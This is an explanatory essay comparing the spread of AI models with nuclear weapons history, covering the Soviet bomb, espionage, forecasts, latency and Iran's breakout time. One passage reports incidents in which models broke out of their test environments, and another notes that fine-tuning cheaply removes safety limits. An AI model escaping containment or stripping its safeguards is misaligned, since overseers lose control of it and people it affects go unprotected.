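# Nuclear latency and the spread of AI capabilities: how fast rivals catch up, and what that means for strategy

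## What does the comparison between bombs and AI models claim?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models have much shorter leads. When one releases a model that beats all others on the standard tests, a rival usually matches its scores within months. Some of those rivals are in China, where researchers say they still trail American laboratories by "months or more", according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

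Nuclear weapons are probably the best-studied case of a dangerous technology that governments tried to hold back. They spread slowly, and more than eighty years after the first test, nine countries have them. People who worry about AI, or who want their country to win at it, therefore often look to nuclear history for guidance. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that this analogy has won out over at least fifty others, including electricity and the Industrial Revolution. How much the analogy helps depends on which similarities people have in mind.

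### What a bomb takes and what a model takes

An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which one splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Only a few materials sustain that reaction fast enough for an explosion, and the two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, known as fissile material. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which does not work in a bomb, and only about 0.7% is the useful uranium-235. The two kinds behave alike chemically and differ in weight by little more than 1%, so a modern enrichment plant spins uranium gas through long rows of centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as the uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. Another plant must then dissolve the used fuel, which is dangerously radioactive, and separate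 out the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Either route takes a country years of building and a great deal of specialised equipment.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology, above all nuclear weapons, to more states or groups, and nonproliferation policy tries to stop it. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, so the policy can concentrate on the few kinds of plant that produce it. For example, *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Reactors and centrifuges are also bulky, so intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing when someone moves them across a border. The line between peaceful and military uses of the atom is arguably softer than Klyman and Piliero suggest, because the centrifuges that make weakly enriched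 fuel for power stations can, with more passes, also make bomb-grade uranium.

The AI models in the comparison are large neural networks, programs that pass their input through many layers of simple calculations. During training, the developer feeds the network text and other data, or gives it tasks and scores the results, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those calculations to improve the output. The final numbers are the model weights. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but they fit in a set of computer files, and anyone who has the files can run or alter the model.

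Training takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, which in practice means time on thousands of specialised chips. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimate that today's largest models use more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest models of 2010. Running a finished model also takes compute. Since autumn 2024, when OpenAI announced models that reason at length before they answer, using more compute at that stage has also improved the answers. A thief who had a model's weights but no chips could therefore do little with them.

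Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and people usually identify frontier models by their benchmark scores. Two models with the same score may still differ a good deal on tasks the benchmark doesn't include.

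Developers also differ in whether they release their models' weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and answers customers' requests from there. It can refuse a request, shut out a customer or withdraw the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterward. It also cannot count on the model's safety limits surviving. Klyman and Piliero point out that fine-tuning, a further and much smaller round of training on chosen data, removes the usual limits cheaply and easily. They add that this is a worry even with closed models.

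### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

"AI spreads faster than the bomb did" makes at least three claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

One claim is that AI followers catch up faster than the Soviet Union did with the bomb. The evidence is the capability lag, which is the time between the leader first having a capability and a rival first having the same one. The dates are easy to establish for the bomb, since a bomb either explodes or it does not. AI models improve by degrees, so the length of the lag depends on which score counts as a match and on whether the benchmark measures anything that matters. The leader also keeps improving. A Chinese model that equals the best American model of last spring may still be behind a model the American company is testing privately.

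How the follower caught up also matters. A short lag shows that the work was quick to repeat if the follower did it independently. If the follower used the leader's published or stolen methods, the short lag is mostly evidence about secrecy, and better secrecy might lengthen it. The Soviet figure has the same complication, because Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb.

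Another claim is that people can copy a finished AI model but not a bomb. A thief who takes a model's weights has the whole model and can make more copies for little more than the price of disk space, while the owner still has the original. Stealing a warhead only moves one weapon from its owner to the thief. To test how much this difference matters, one would look at cases where weights were stolen or released, and check whether the recipients had the chips to run the model at scale and whether they could improve it or were left with a version that became outdated.

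Either the claim about copying or the claim about speed could be true while the other is false. A company could be ten years ahead of everyone and have its model's weights leak on the day it finishes training. Rivals could also match each new model within weeks by their own efforts, even if every company guarded its weights perfectly.

The remaining claim is that a country can stop just short of building a nuclear weapon. It can build enrichment plants for its power stations and train engineers without making a bomb, knowing that it could produce one fairly quickly. This ability is called nuclear latency. The evidence for the nuclear half of the claim is historical, and concerns which countries have been in that position and whether others treated them differently because of it. The AI half is harder even to state. One would have to find a developer or government that has the chips, data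 and staff for a dangerous model but holds off from training it, and outsiders would need some way to see this. It is also unclear what stopping short would mean for a technology that is useful, and on sale, at every stage.

### Two strategies that rest on the comparison

These claims matter because governments and companies have plans that depend on them. The plans fall roughly into two kinds.

In a monopoly-based strategy, the leader reaches some capability first and uses its time alone to do something that it could not do, or could not do safely, once a rival has the same capability. It might build a military advantage, bargain from strength, or do safety research. The strategy works only if the length of the lead, *L*, is greater than the time the leader needs for its purpose, *T*. A short lead can be enough, since a month is plenty for a job that takes a week. Anyone who proposes this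 strategy should estimate both *L* and *T*, but *T* gets much less attention.

American officials do reason this way. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons quotes this recommendation, along with Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, describes experts and officials as regularly drawing on the atomic age, including the brief American nuclear monopoly, when they think about superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field.

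How much a lead matters depends on how AI's benefits arrive, and Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases. In one, capabilities improve gradually as a developer uses more resources. A country that is somewhat behind is only somewhat worse off, and has little reason to attack the leader's AI programme because attacking would leave it worse off than waiting. In the other, capabilities jump at a threshold, and reaching it slightly earlier could be decisive. The country that is behind then has a much stronger incentive to strike before the leader gets there. A short lead therefore matters most when a rival has the most reason to shorten it, so an estimate of *L* that ignores the rival's reaction is likely to be too long. Pruet and colleagues treat which case is real as an open technical question, and mention a third possibility in between, AI with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow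 areas such as hacking.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote about the Manhattan Project in 2022, disagrees with people who would leave work on AI safety until just before very powerful systems arrive. Ord argues that key ideas would leak even under secrecy as tight as that at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, so rival teams would stay close behind and little time would remain for safety work. In the notation above, he expects *L* to be small however hard the leader tries to keep its ideas secret.

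To keep a technology from spreading, a nonproliferation strategy needs something scarce that someone can guard. For the bomb, that is fissile material, and for AI the usual candidate is the advanced chip. Hatz finds several proposals of this sort, including "Chips for Peace", in which a group of states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and together withhold essential inputs from countries that stay outside. Supporters of the parallel admit that it has limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and a developer that releases its model's weights gives others the trained model without their needing the chips that produced it.

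The amount of computing a dangerous capability requires also matters. Pruet and colleagues observe that if important thresholds require far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them. If the thresholds require little computing, small groups might develop destabilising military capabilities. Guarding chips is therefore much more effective in the first case than in the second.

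A government might also guard the closed model itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government put an export control on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two most powerful models from the American company Anthropic, forcing the company to cut off access to them. Two weeks later the government let a restricted group of US partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June CIA director John Ratcliffe said it would be "not misplaced" to describe the capabilities of such models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*.

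The same measure can serve both strategies, which is one reason people confuse them. American limits on chip exports to China, for example, slow a rival down and also keep a scarce input from some actors. As part of a monopoly strategy, the limits succeed if they hold China back for long enough, even if it eventually catches up. Nonproliferation is more demanding, because it fails once a dangerous capability reaches the wrong people by any route, including a free download. Fast catching up is therefore mainly a problem for a monopoly strategy, while easy copying is mainly a problem for nonproliferation.

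### Those who object to the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear model for AI outright, chiefly because they think AI has no ingredient as scarce and controllable as fissile material. Klyman and Piliero accept part of the parallel, since both technologies need finite physical inputs, and in AI's case the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. But they think the differences matter more, including who builds the technology. In 2023, firms produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two.

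Gibbons objects that the comparison misguides policy, but she accepts one part of it. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. A launch kills directly and within the hour, however, while a released model does harm later, through what its users choose to do with it. According to *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian news report by Digi24, a critique in *Foreign Affairs* adds that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to alarm the public, and that recent incidents in which models broke out of their test environments are unlikely to create lasting political pressure for oversight.

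The objection in China is to the politics of the comparison. *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, discusses an American commentator's remark that Washington treats advanced AI like nuclear weapons, while Beijing treats it more like nuclear energy, something to share and sell. The editorial argues that the weapons view is dangerous because it assumes that security can come only from technological monopoly. China would gain from freer trade in chips, so the editorial is not neutral, but it describes the assumption behind a monopoly-based strategy fairly accurately.

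Hatz defends the comparison without claiming that bombs and models are much alike. She argues that the nuclear case offers well-developed concepts for thinking about rivalry, and that it is useful to know when a policy that worked for the bomb would fail for AI. Her review includes a study that draws a lesson for AI from a nuclear failure. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused, according to the study, because it saw the proposal as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The study concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

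## How long did the American nuclear monopoly last, and what did it gain?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Soviet negotiators had refused in 1946 to make it permanent.

American officials learned that the monopoly was over after a weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up unusual radioactivity on its filter papers on 3 September (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*). On 23 September President Harry Truman announced that an atomic explosion had taken place in the Soviet Union. Most of his advisers had expected the monopoly to last several more years.

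### The Soviet path to a bomb

Soviet physicists were studying nuclear chain reactions years before 1945. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian who knew several of them, describes how Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a chain reaction between 1939 and 1941. In one paper, which went unpublished because of the German invasion, they calculated that about 10 kilograms of fissile material would be enough for a bomb.

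The invasion stopped most of this work. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years, but nobody acted on it. The German army was closing in on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, but it stayed small. Holloway calculates that it employed perhaps a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

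After Hiroshima, Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet bomb programme. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he signed a decree that gave the bomb priority over everything else and set up an organisation to build the plants. The following January he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in 1951, in a country that had lost some 26 or 27 million people in the war.

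About half of those people were looking for or mining uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from, because hardly anyone had prospected for it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly cornered 97% of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. A Soviet team searching Germany in 1945 found about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The ore was generally poor. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), Soviet plants often had to use ore with 1 or 2% uranium, while the United States had a near-monopoly on ore with 50% or more.

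Kurchatov's team started an experimental reactor in December 1946, four years after the first American one. Problems with the first Soviet reactor built to produce plutonium then kept it shut for a year, and the enrichment plants yielded no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to explain the repeated delays. The Soviet test in August 1949 came earlier than Washington expected, though it was well behind Moscow's schedule.

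The device followed the design of the plutonium bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to work quickly, and that copying a bomb that had already worked was the fastest way.

### What the forecasters expected

American planners needed to know how long the monopoly would last. They could rely on atomic bombs to offset the much larger Soviet army only if it was going to continue; otherwise they would have to pay far more for a large army of their own.

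Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American scientific research during the war, told War Secretary Henry Stimson that the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. In the June 1945 Franck Report, excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck argued against using the bomb on a Japanese city without warning. They also expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years.

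Groves was much more confident. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* traces three forecasts he made in three months of 1945. In September he gave the Soviets up to ten years to build a bomb, and by November he said 15 to 20. The official estimates came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analysis office of what became the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

| Forecaster | When | Soviet bomb expected | Source |
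|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 1947–48 | OSTI |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948–49 | Arms Control Wonk |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 | Gordin |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, probably the later date | Gordin |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 | Gordin |
| ORE | October 1946 | 1950–53 | Steury |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | Gordin |
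| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | Steury |

Nearly everyone predicted too late a date for the first Soviet bomb, and Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates. Groves knew that he had cornered uranium supplies, but this was so secret that he could not use it to defend his forecast in public. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many physicists thought of the bomb as mainly a physics problem, and they had met enough Soviet physicists before the war to know that the Soviets could solve it.

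Groves was right that a shortage of uranium and ruined heavy industry would hold the Soviet programme back, but he did not foresee that a dictator could push a starving country's resources into one project and strip factories from Eastern Europe. Bush, Conant and the Franck group made the closest forecasts, but they may have been lucky, so this doesn't show that the physicists understood the problem better. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years. The Soviet programme took four years from Hiroshima, with a much poorer economy but the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

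ORE's mistake is easier to trace, because it came from one wrong date. In June 1947 its analysts believed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, two years and seven months before Trinity. Adding that interval to June 1947 gave January 1950, which ORE called the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. Kurchatov's reactor had in fact started in late December 1946, and counting from then gives August 1949, the month of the test. The method was sound, though the exact match is partly luck, since the Soviet programme lost time in its plants and saved time on design.

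Over the next two years the analysts moved away from that figure, mostly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. They trusted prewar geological surveys that showed little on Soviet territory, and they believed Western export controls were working. But a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld in East Germany reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. The shipments implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed that this did not fit their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, but they did not change the estimate.

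The last estimate before the test had a similar gap. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more atoms, and the usual choices are graphite and heavy water. Kurchatov's reactors used graphite. In a cover note of July 1949, a State Department (1949) official explained that there was firm proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, which could not lead to a bomb before mid-1951, but not even rumours of graphite pure enough for a reactor. The official did not rule out graphite, and the earliest date stayed at mid-1950 because there was evidence of a plant for extracting plutonium.

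Gordin adds that, Soviet secrecy aside, forecasters rarely said whether having the bomb meant a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile or a weapon that could reach Chicago. "Five years" was a popular answer in 1945 and still popular in 1948. That year Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote that the Soviets would not have a bomb for a long time to come. He admitted at a hearing in 1954 that this was "a bad guess."

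### What the spies saved

None of these forecasts explicitly accounted for espionage. The two most important Soviet spies at Los Alamos were Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British subject, and Ted Hall, the youngest physicist there. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin singles out one crucial fact that both passed on.

The simplest atomic bomb works like a gun, firing one lump of fissile material into another so that together they are large enough to explode. This works with highly enriched uranium, but plutonium made in a reactor gives off stray neutrons that set off the chain reaction before the lumps have properly come together, so the bomb fizzles. A plutonium bomb has to use implosion instead, in which explosives arranged around a sphere squeeze the plutonium from all sides at once. Soviet physicists could not have discovered the problem with the gun design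 themselves until they had made some plutonium to test.

Historians disagree about how much more the spies provided. Holloway thinks Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Gordin thinks the Soviets got the basic idea of implosion and had to work out the rest. He adds that none of the documents included a scale, so nobody could tell from them how large a factory needed to be.

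Most estimates of the time saved fall between six months and two years:

- Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet project, said one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).
- Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviets between one and two years, as the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* records.
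- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.
- Holloway's view, in a profile by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), is that the stolen secrets saved months or even years.

A rough check gives a similar answer. Los Alamos discovered the problem with plutonium in 1944 and took about a year from then to reach the Trinity test. Soviet designers making the same discovery in the late 1940s would probably have needed at least that long. Their other option was to wait for enriched uranium in 1951 and build a gun-type bomb, which would have delayed them by about two years or somewhat more.

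Nobody can say more exactly how much espionage helped the Soviet program, partly because some of the witnesses had an interest in the answer. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information had made the bomb possible, and the scientists responded by publishing the secret record to show how much they had done themselves. The information also took time to use, because Beria did not trust it and had separate laboratories check it repeatedly. Only a few senior people were allowed to see it, and colleagues who did not know that Kurchatov had intelligence reports credited him with remarkable intuition.

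On 12 August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Groves had let it include anything that a well-equipped laboratory could work out in a year or two. Readers could learn which methods had worked, what plants a country would need and roughly in what order to do things. Soviet officials had it translated and distributed it widely, which they could never do with the spies' reports. Gordin thinks that most of the information the Soviets needed came from open sources like this one, and that they would have built a bomb "in not much longer" without any spies. Barton Bernstein, another of the historians writing with Schweber and colleagues, considers it still unclear how much the Smyth Report sped up the Soviet project.

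Neither Fuchs nor Smyth could supply the Soviets with uranium, or with the reactors and plutonium that required it, as Flerov himself pointed out. This explains why so much stolen and published information shortened the Soviet programme by only perhaps a quarter or a third, and why the programme still took longer than the American one. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

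### Other followers, and the long wait for parity

Other countries took longer than the Soviet Union. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, seven years after Trinity, although its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and its government had decided to build a bomb as early as 1941. France followed in February 1960, after fourteen and a half years, and China in October 1964, after nineteen. These lags are a poor measure of how hard the job was, because they partly reflect when each government chose to start and how much it was willing to spend. The British case suggests even first-hand knowledge of the leader's methods does not guarantee a short lag. In AI, followers usually match the leader's scores within months, and no government has to make a comparable decision first.

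How far the Soviet Union lagged on the hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as one. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, which releases more energy, and with the right design its power has no theoretical upper limit. The United States tested such a design in November 1952. The test, called Mike, released as much energy as ten million tons of TNT (ten megatons). In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested Andrei Sakharov's "layer cake", which alternated layers of fissile material and fusion fuel. It yielded 400 kilotons, one twenty-fifth as much as Mike.

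The Soviets were nine months behind if the layer cake counts as a hydrogen bomb, and three years behind if it doesn't. The case for counting it is that it used fusion, and that Mike was the size of a building and too big for any aircraft to carry. But engineers could not keep scaling up the layer cake, as they could Mike's two-stage design. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb, with a yield of 1.6 megatons, in November 1955, and most historians who are interested in the design measure the lag to that date.

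Spies don't seem to have made much difference here. Fuchs had passed on an early American concept in 1948, but Holloway finds no evidence that intelligence played a role in the layer cake, and he argues that the Soviets found the two-stage design themselves. Shortly before the 1955 test, Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but thought it likely from the size of the American explosions. Knowing what a rival has achieved can evidently help a great deal, even without knowing how it was done.

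The Soviet Union also took much longer to match the American arsenal than to test its first bomb. It used up its only bomb in the test of August 1949, when the United States had about 170. Until about 1954, when the good figures end, the Soviet stockpile was around a tenth the size of the American one. The American stockpile then grew to about 20,000 by 1960. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leadership decided to match the American numbers. Holloway thinks their reason was mainly political, because they believed Washington would not otherwise treat them as equals. The Soviet stockpile caught up only in the late 1970s, more than thirty years after Trinity, so the lag in numbers was about eight times as long as the lag between the two countries' first tests.

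### What the monopoly bought

The American arsenal was tiny during the monopoly. It held 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to figures the US government released decades later. At the time, even Congress did not know the numbers. According to Bernstein, military planners expected a war against the Soviet Union to be long and exhausting even with the bomb. They thought it would be fought in Europe, with conventional as well as atomic weapons.

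Some officials hoped to trade the monopoly for a lasting agreement while they still had it. In September 1945, Henry Stimson estimated in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb. He argued that the exact date mattered much less than whether they would be willing partners by then, and he wanted to approach them directly. Truman's Cabinet was unenthusiastic. According to OSTI, about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen polled that month opposed sharing atomic secrets.

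The United States made a formal offer the following year. A group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, drawing heavily on Oppenheimer's ideas, proposed an international authority to control uranium and the plants that could make bomb material. Under this proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Americans would disclose what they knew in stages. Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed to the negotiations, presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June 1946, with penalties no country could veto.

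The problem was the order of the stages. In Bernstein's reading, the Soviet Union would have had to let inspectors in early and then trust the United States to share its secrets later. If the Americans had backed out halfway, they would have kept the bomb and learned a great deal about Soviet territory. Gordin replies that this was more true of Baruch's version than of the original. The plan also depended on the mistaken belief that the United States could control the uranium supply, the same belief that had made the forecasts wrong.

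A fairer plan might not have done any better. Carl Robichaud notes in an essay for Asterisk that Andrei Gromyko, then a Soviet diplomat and later foreign minister, was certain in retrospect that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Holloway once believed that earlier openness could have prevented the arms race, but changed his mind while writing his book on Stalin and the bomb. He still thinks relations might have been less poisonous if Truman had spoken frankly to Stalin in July 1945, when Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies.

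The other way to make a monopoly last is by force. Advocates of preventive war, which a country starts because it expects to be in a worse position later, argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, or at least threaten to, before it had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. Soviet leaders seem to have taken the danger seriously. Gordin thinks this is one reason why they hinted in 1947 that they already had the secret of the bomb, and why they kept quiet after they tested one.

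Calls for preventive war from within the US government were loudest after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he was ready to bomb the Soviet atomic sites. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper, had already rejected preventive war that April. Officials thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and they doubted it would work, because the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia after an atomic attack.

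A much later study at Sarov, the main Russian weapons laboratory, concluded that even the thousand or so atomic bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. It found that the thermonuclear arsenal of 1957 could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. If that is right, the United States needed more than eight years (*T*) to build a war-winning arsenal, and its lead (*L*) was four years. The forecasts probably mattered too, because people who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to decide on something as terrible as starting a war in 1948.

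The monopoly might still have frightened Soviet leaders into giving way on smaller things. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, expected this. The historian Gar Alperovitz made the best-known case that Truman's government practised "atomic diplomacy" over Eastern Europe in 1945. At least one event fits, as Bulgaria's Soviet-backed government postponed an election that August after Western protests. Bernstein leaves open whether the bomb led the Soviets to ease their policies in Eastern Europe.

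Holloway thinks Stalin anticipated the tactic. Stalin wanted his own bomb as soon as possible, and in the meantime to deny the Americans any diplomatic advantage by showing that he could not be intimidated. He scolded his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for being too soft on the West, and told a British journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. If Holloway is right, the monopoly may have made Stalin harder to bargain with.

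The main test came in June 1948, when Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, though these could not carry atomic bombs. He would not endorse plans for using the bomb and told the military to plan with conventional weapons. An airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade, which ended in May 1949. The bomb may explain why Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, but Stalin did not want a war in the 1940s anyway and expected the next one in twenty or thirty years. Bernstein thinks it highly likely that the bomb deterred nothing significant, because Stalin had no real intention of expanding by military force.

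The best evidence that the monopoly gave the United States leverage is probably what happened when it ended. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin whether he could now invade the South, and this time Stalin agreed, although he knew the Soviet test had used up his only bomb. Gordin considers the test a major motive for the invasion of June 1950, but warns that the picture is unclear without the North Korean archives. If he is right, the monopoly had been holding Stalin back. But the test was not the only thing that had changed, since the Communists had won the Chinese civil war in 1949 and American troops had left South Korea.

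The monopoly's clearest benefit was that it let the United States spend less on defence. Truman's government demobilised most of its wartime army and counted on the bomb to compensate. After the Soviet test, Acheson and Paul Nitze, who wrote most of NSC-68, wanted to roughly triple the military budget, but Truman resisted until the Korean War began, ten months after the monopoly had ended.

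## What is nuclear latency, and what does it give a state?

A state has nuclear latency when it has the means to build a nuclear bomb but hasn't built one. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries built plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium between 1939 and 2012, and only ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons. Some of the rest, like the Netherlands, seem only to have wanted reactor fuel, but at least a dozen others built their plants partly for military reasons.

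### Who counts as latent

Fuhrmann and Tkach define a latent state by its plants for making fissile material, because this is the hardest step towards a bomb. They searched the public record for plants in all 69 countries that had run a research reactor, a small reactor used for experiments, assuming that a country without one was unlikely to manage an enrichment plant. They required at least two independent sources for each plant, and recorded its dates, size and purpose, whether the country had built it in secret and whether international inspectors could visit. Their dataset has 241 plants, but an online copy, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253, so the count isn't quite settled. It may also be too low for recent years, since 21 of the 31 countries with plants built at least one in secret.

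The total of 31 covers more than seventy years, and in the peak year, 1987, only 22 countries had plants in operation. The definition is also broad, since a country qualifies with a single laboratory that could never produce enough material for a bomb. Romania and Algeria are on the list with one plant each. In his later work, Fuhrmann separates partial latency (laboratory work only) from full latency (a plant large enough to supply at least one weapon).

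Older measures were based on a country's whole industrial base. One from 1984 combined ten indicators, including steel production, electricity supply and the number of chemists, and classed 34 states as latent. Later versions put the number in the high forties. Fuhrmann and Tkach object that these indicators pick out the wrong countries. One widely used index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its maximum score for 2001, though none could make fissile material.

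New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* goes further and treats latency as the "default" condition of the nuclear era, partly because secret foreign help has often helped start weapons programmes. The wide view is right that a rich industrial country doesn't necessarily need an existing plant to get a bomb soon. The United States had made little progress on enrichment when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it had a bomb less than four years later. Fuhrmann thinks such a country might now do it in under a year if it made the bomb its top priority. But few programmes are that urgent, and countries have taken about ten years on average to produce significant amounts of fissile material.

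### Breakout time

Analysts usually quantify how close a country is to a nuclear weapon by estimating its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon after deciding to. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges the country has, how good they are, and, usually most of all, how much enriched uranium it already has.

A country with a large stock of uranium enriched to 20% has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapon grade. Uranium for power stations is typically 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium is usually over 90%, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's weapons. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. Removing another 140 gives 20%, and removing about 27 more gives 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235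 along the way, and the effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but most of the work still comes before 20%.

Governments have published more estimates of breakout time for Iran than for any other country. In 2015 Iran signed an agreement with the United States and five other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). American officials put Iran's breakout time before the agreement at two or three months, and designed the limits to stretch it to at least a year. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at no more than 3.67%, and could enrich with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and in April 2021 it started enriching to 60%.

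In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days. Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at "one or two weeks" in July 2024. By then the figure was no longer very informative, because it could hardly get any shorter while Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. When Israel attacked in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the agency's standard, that was enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

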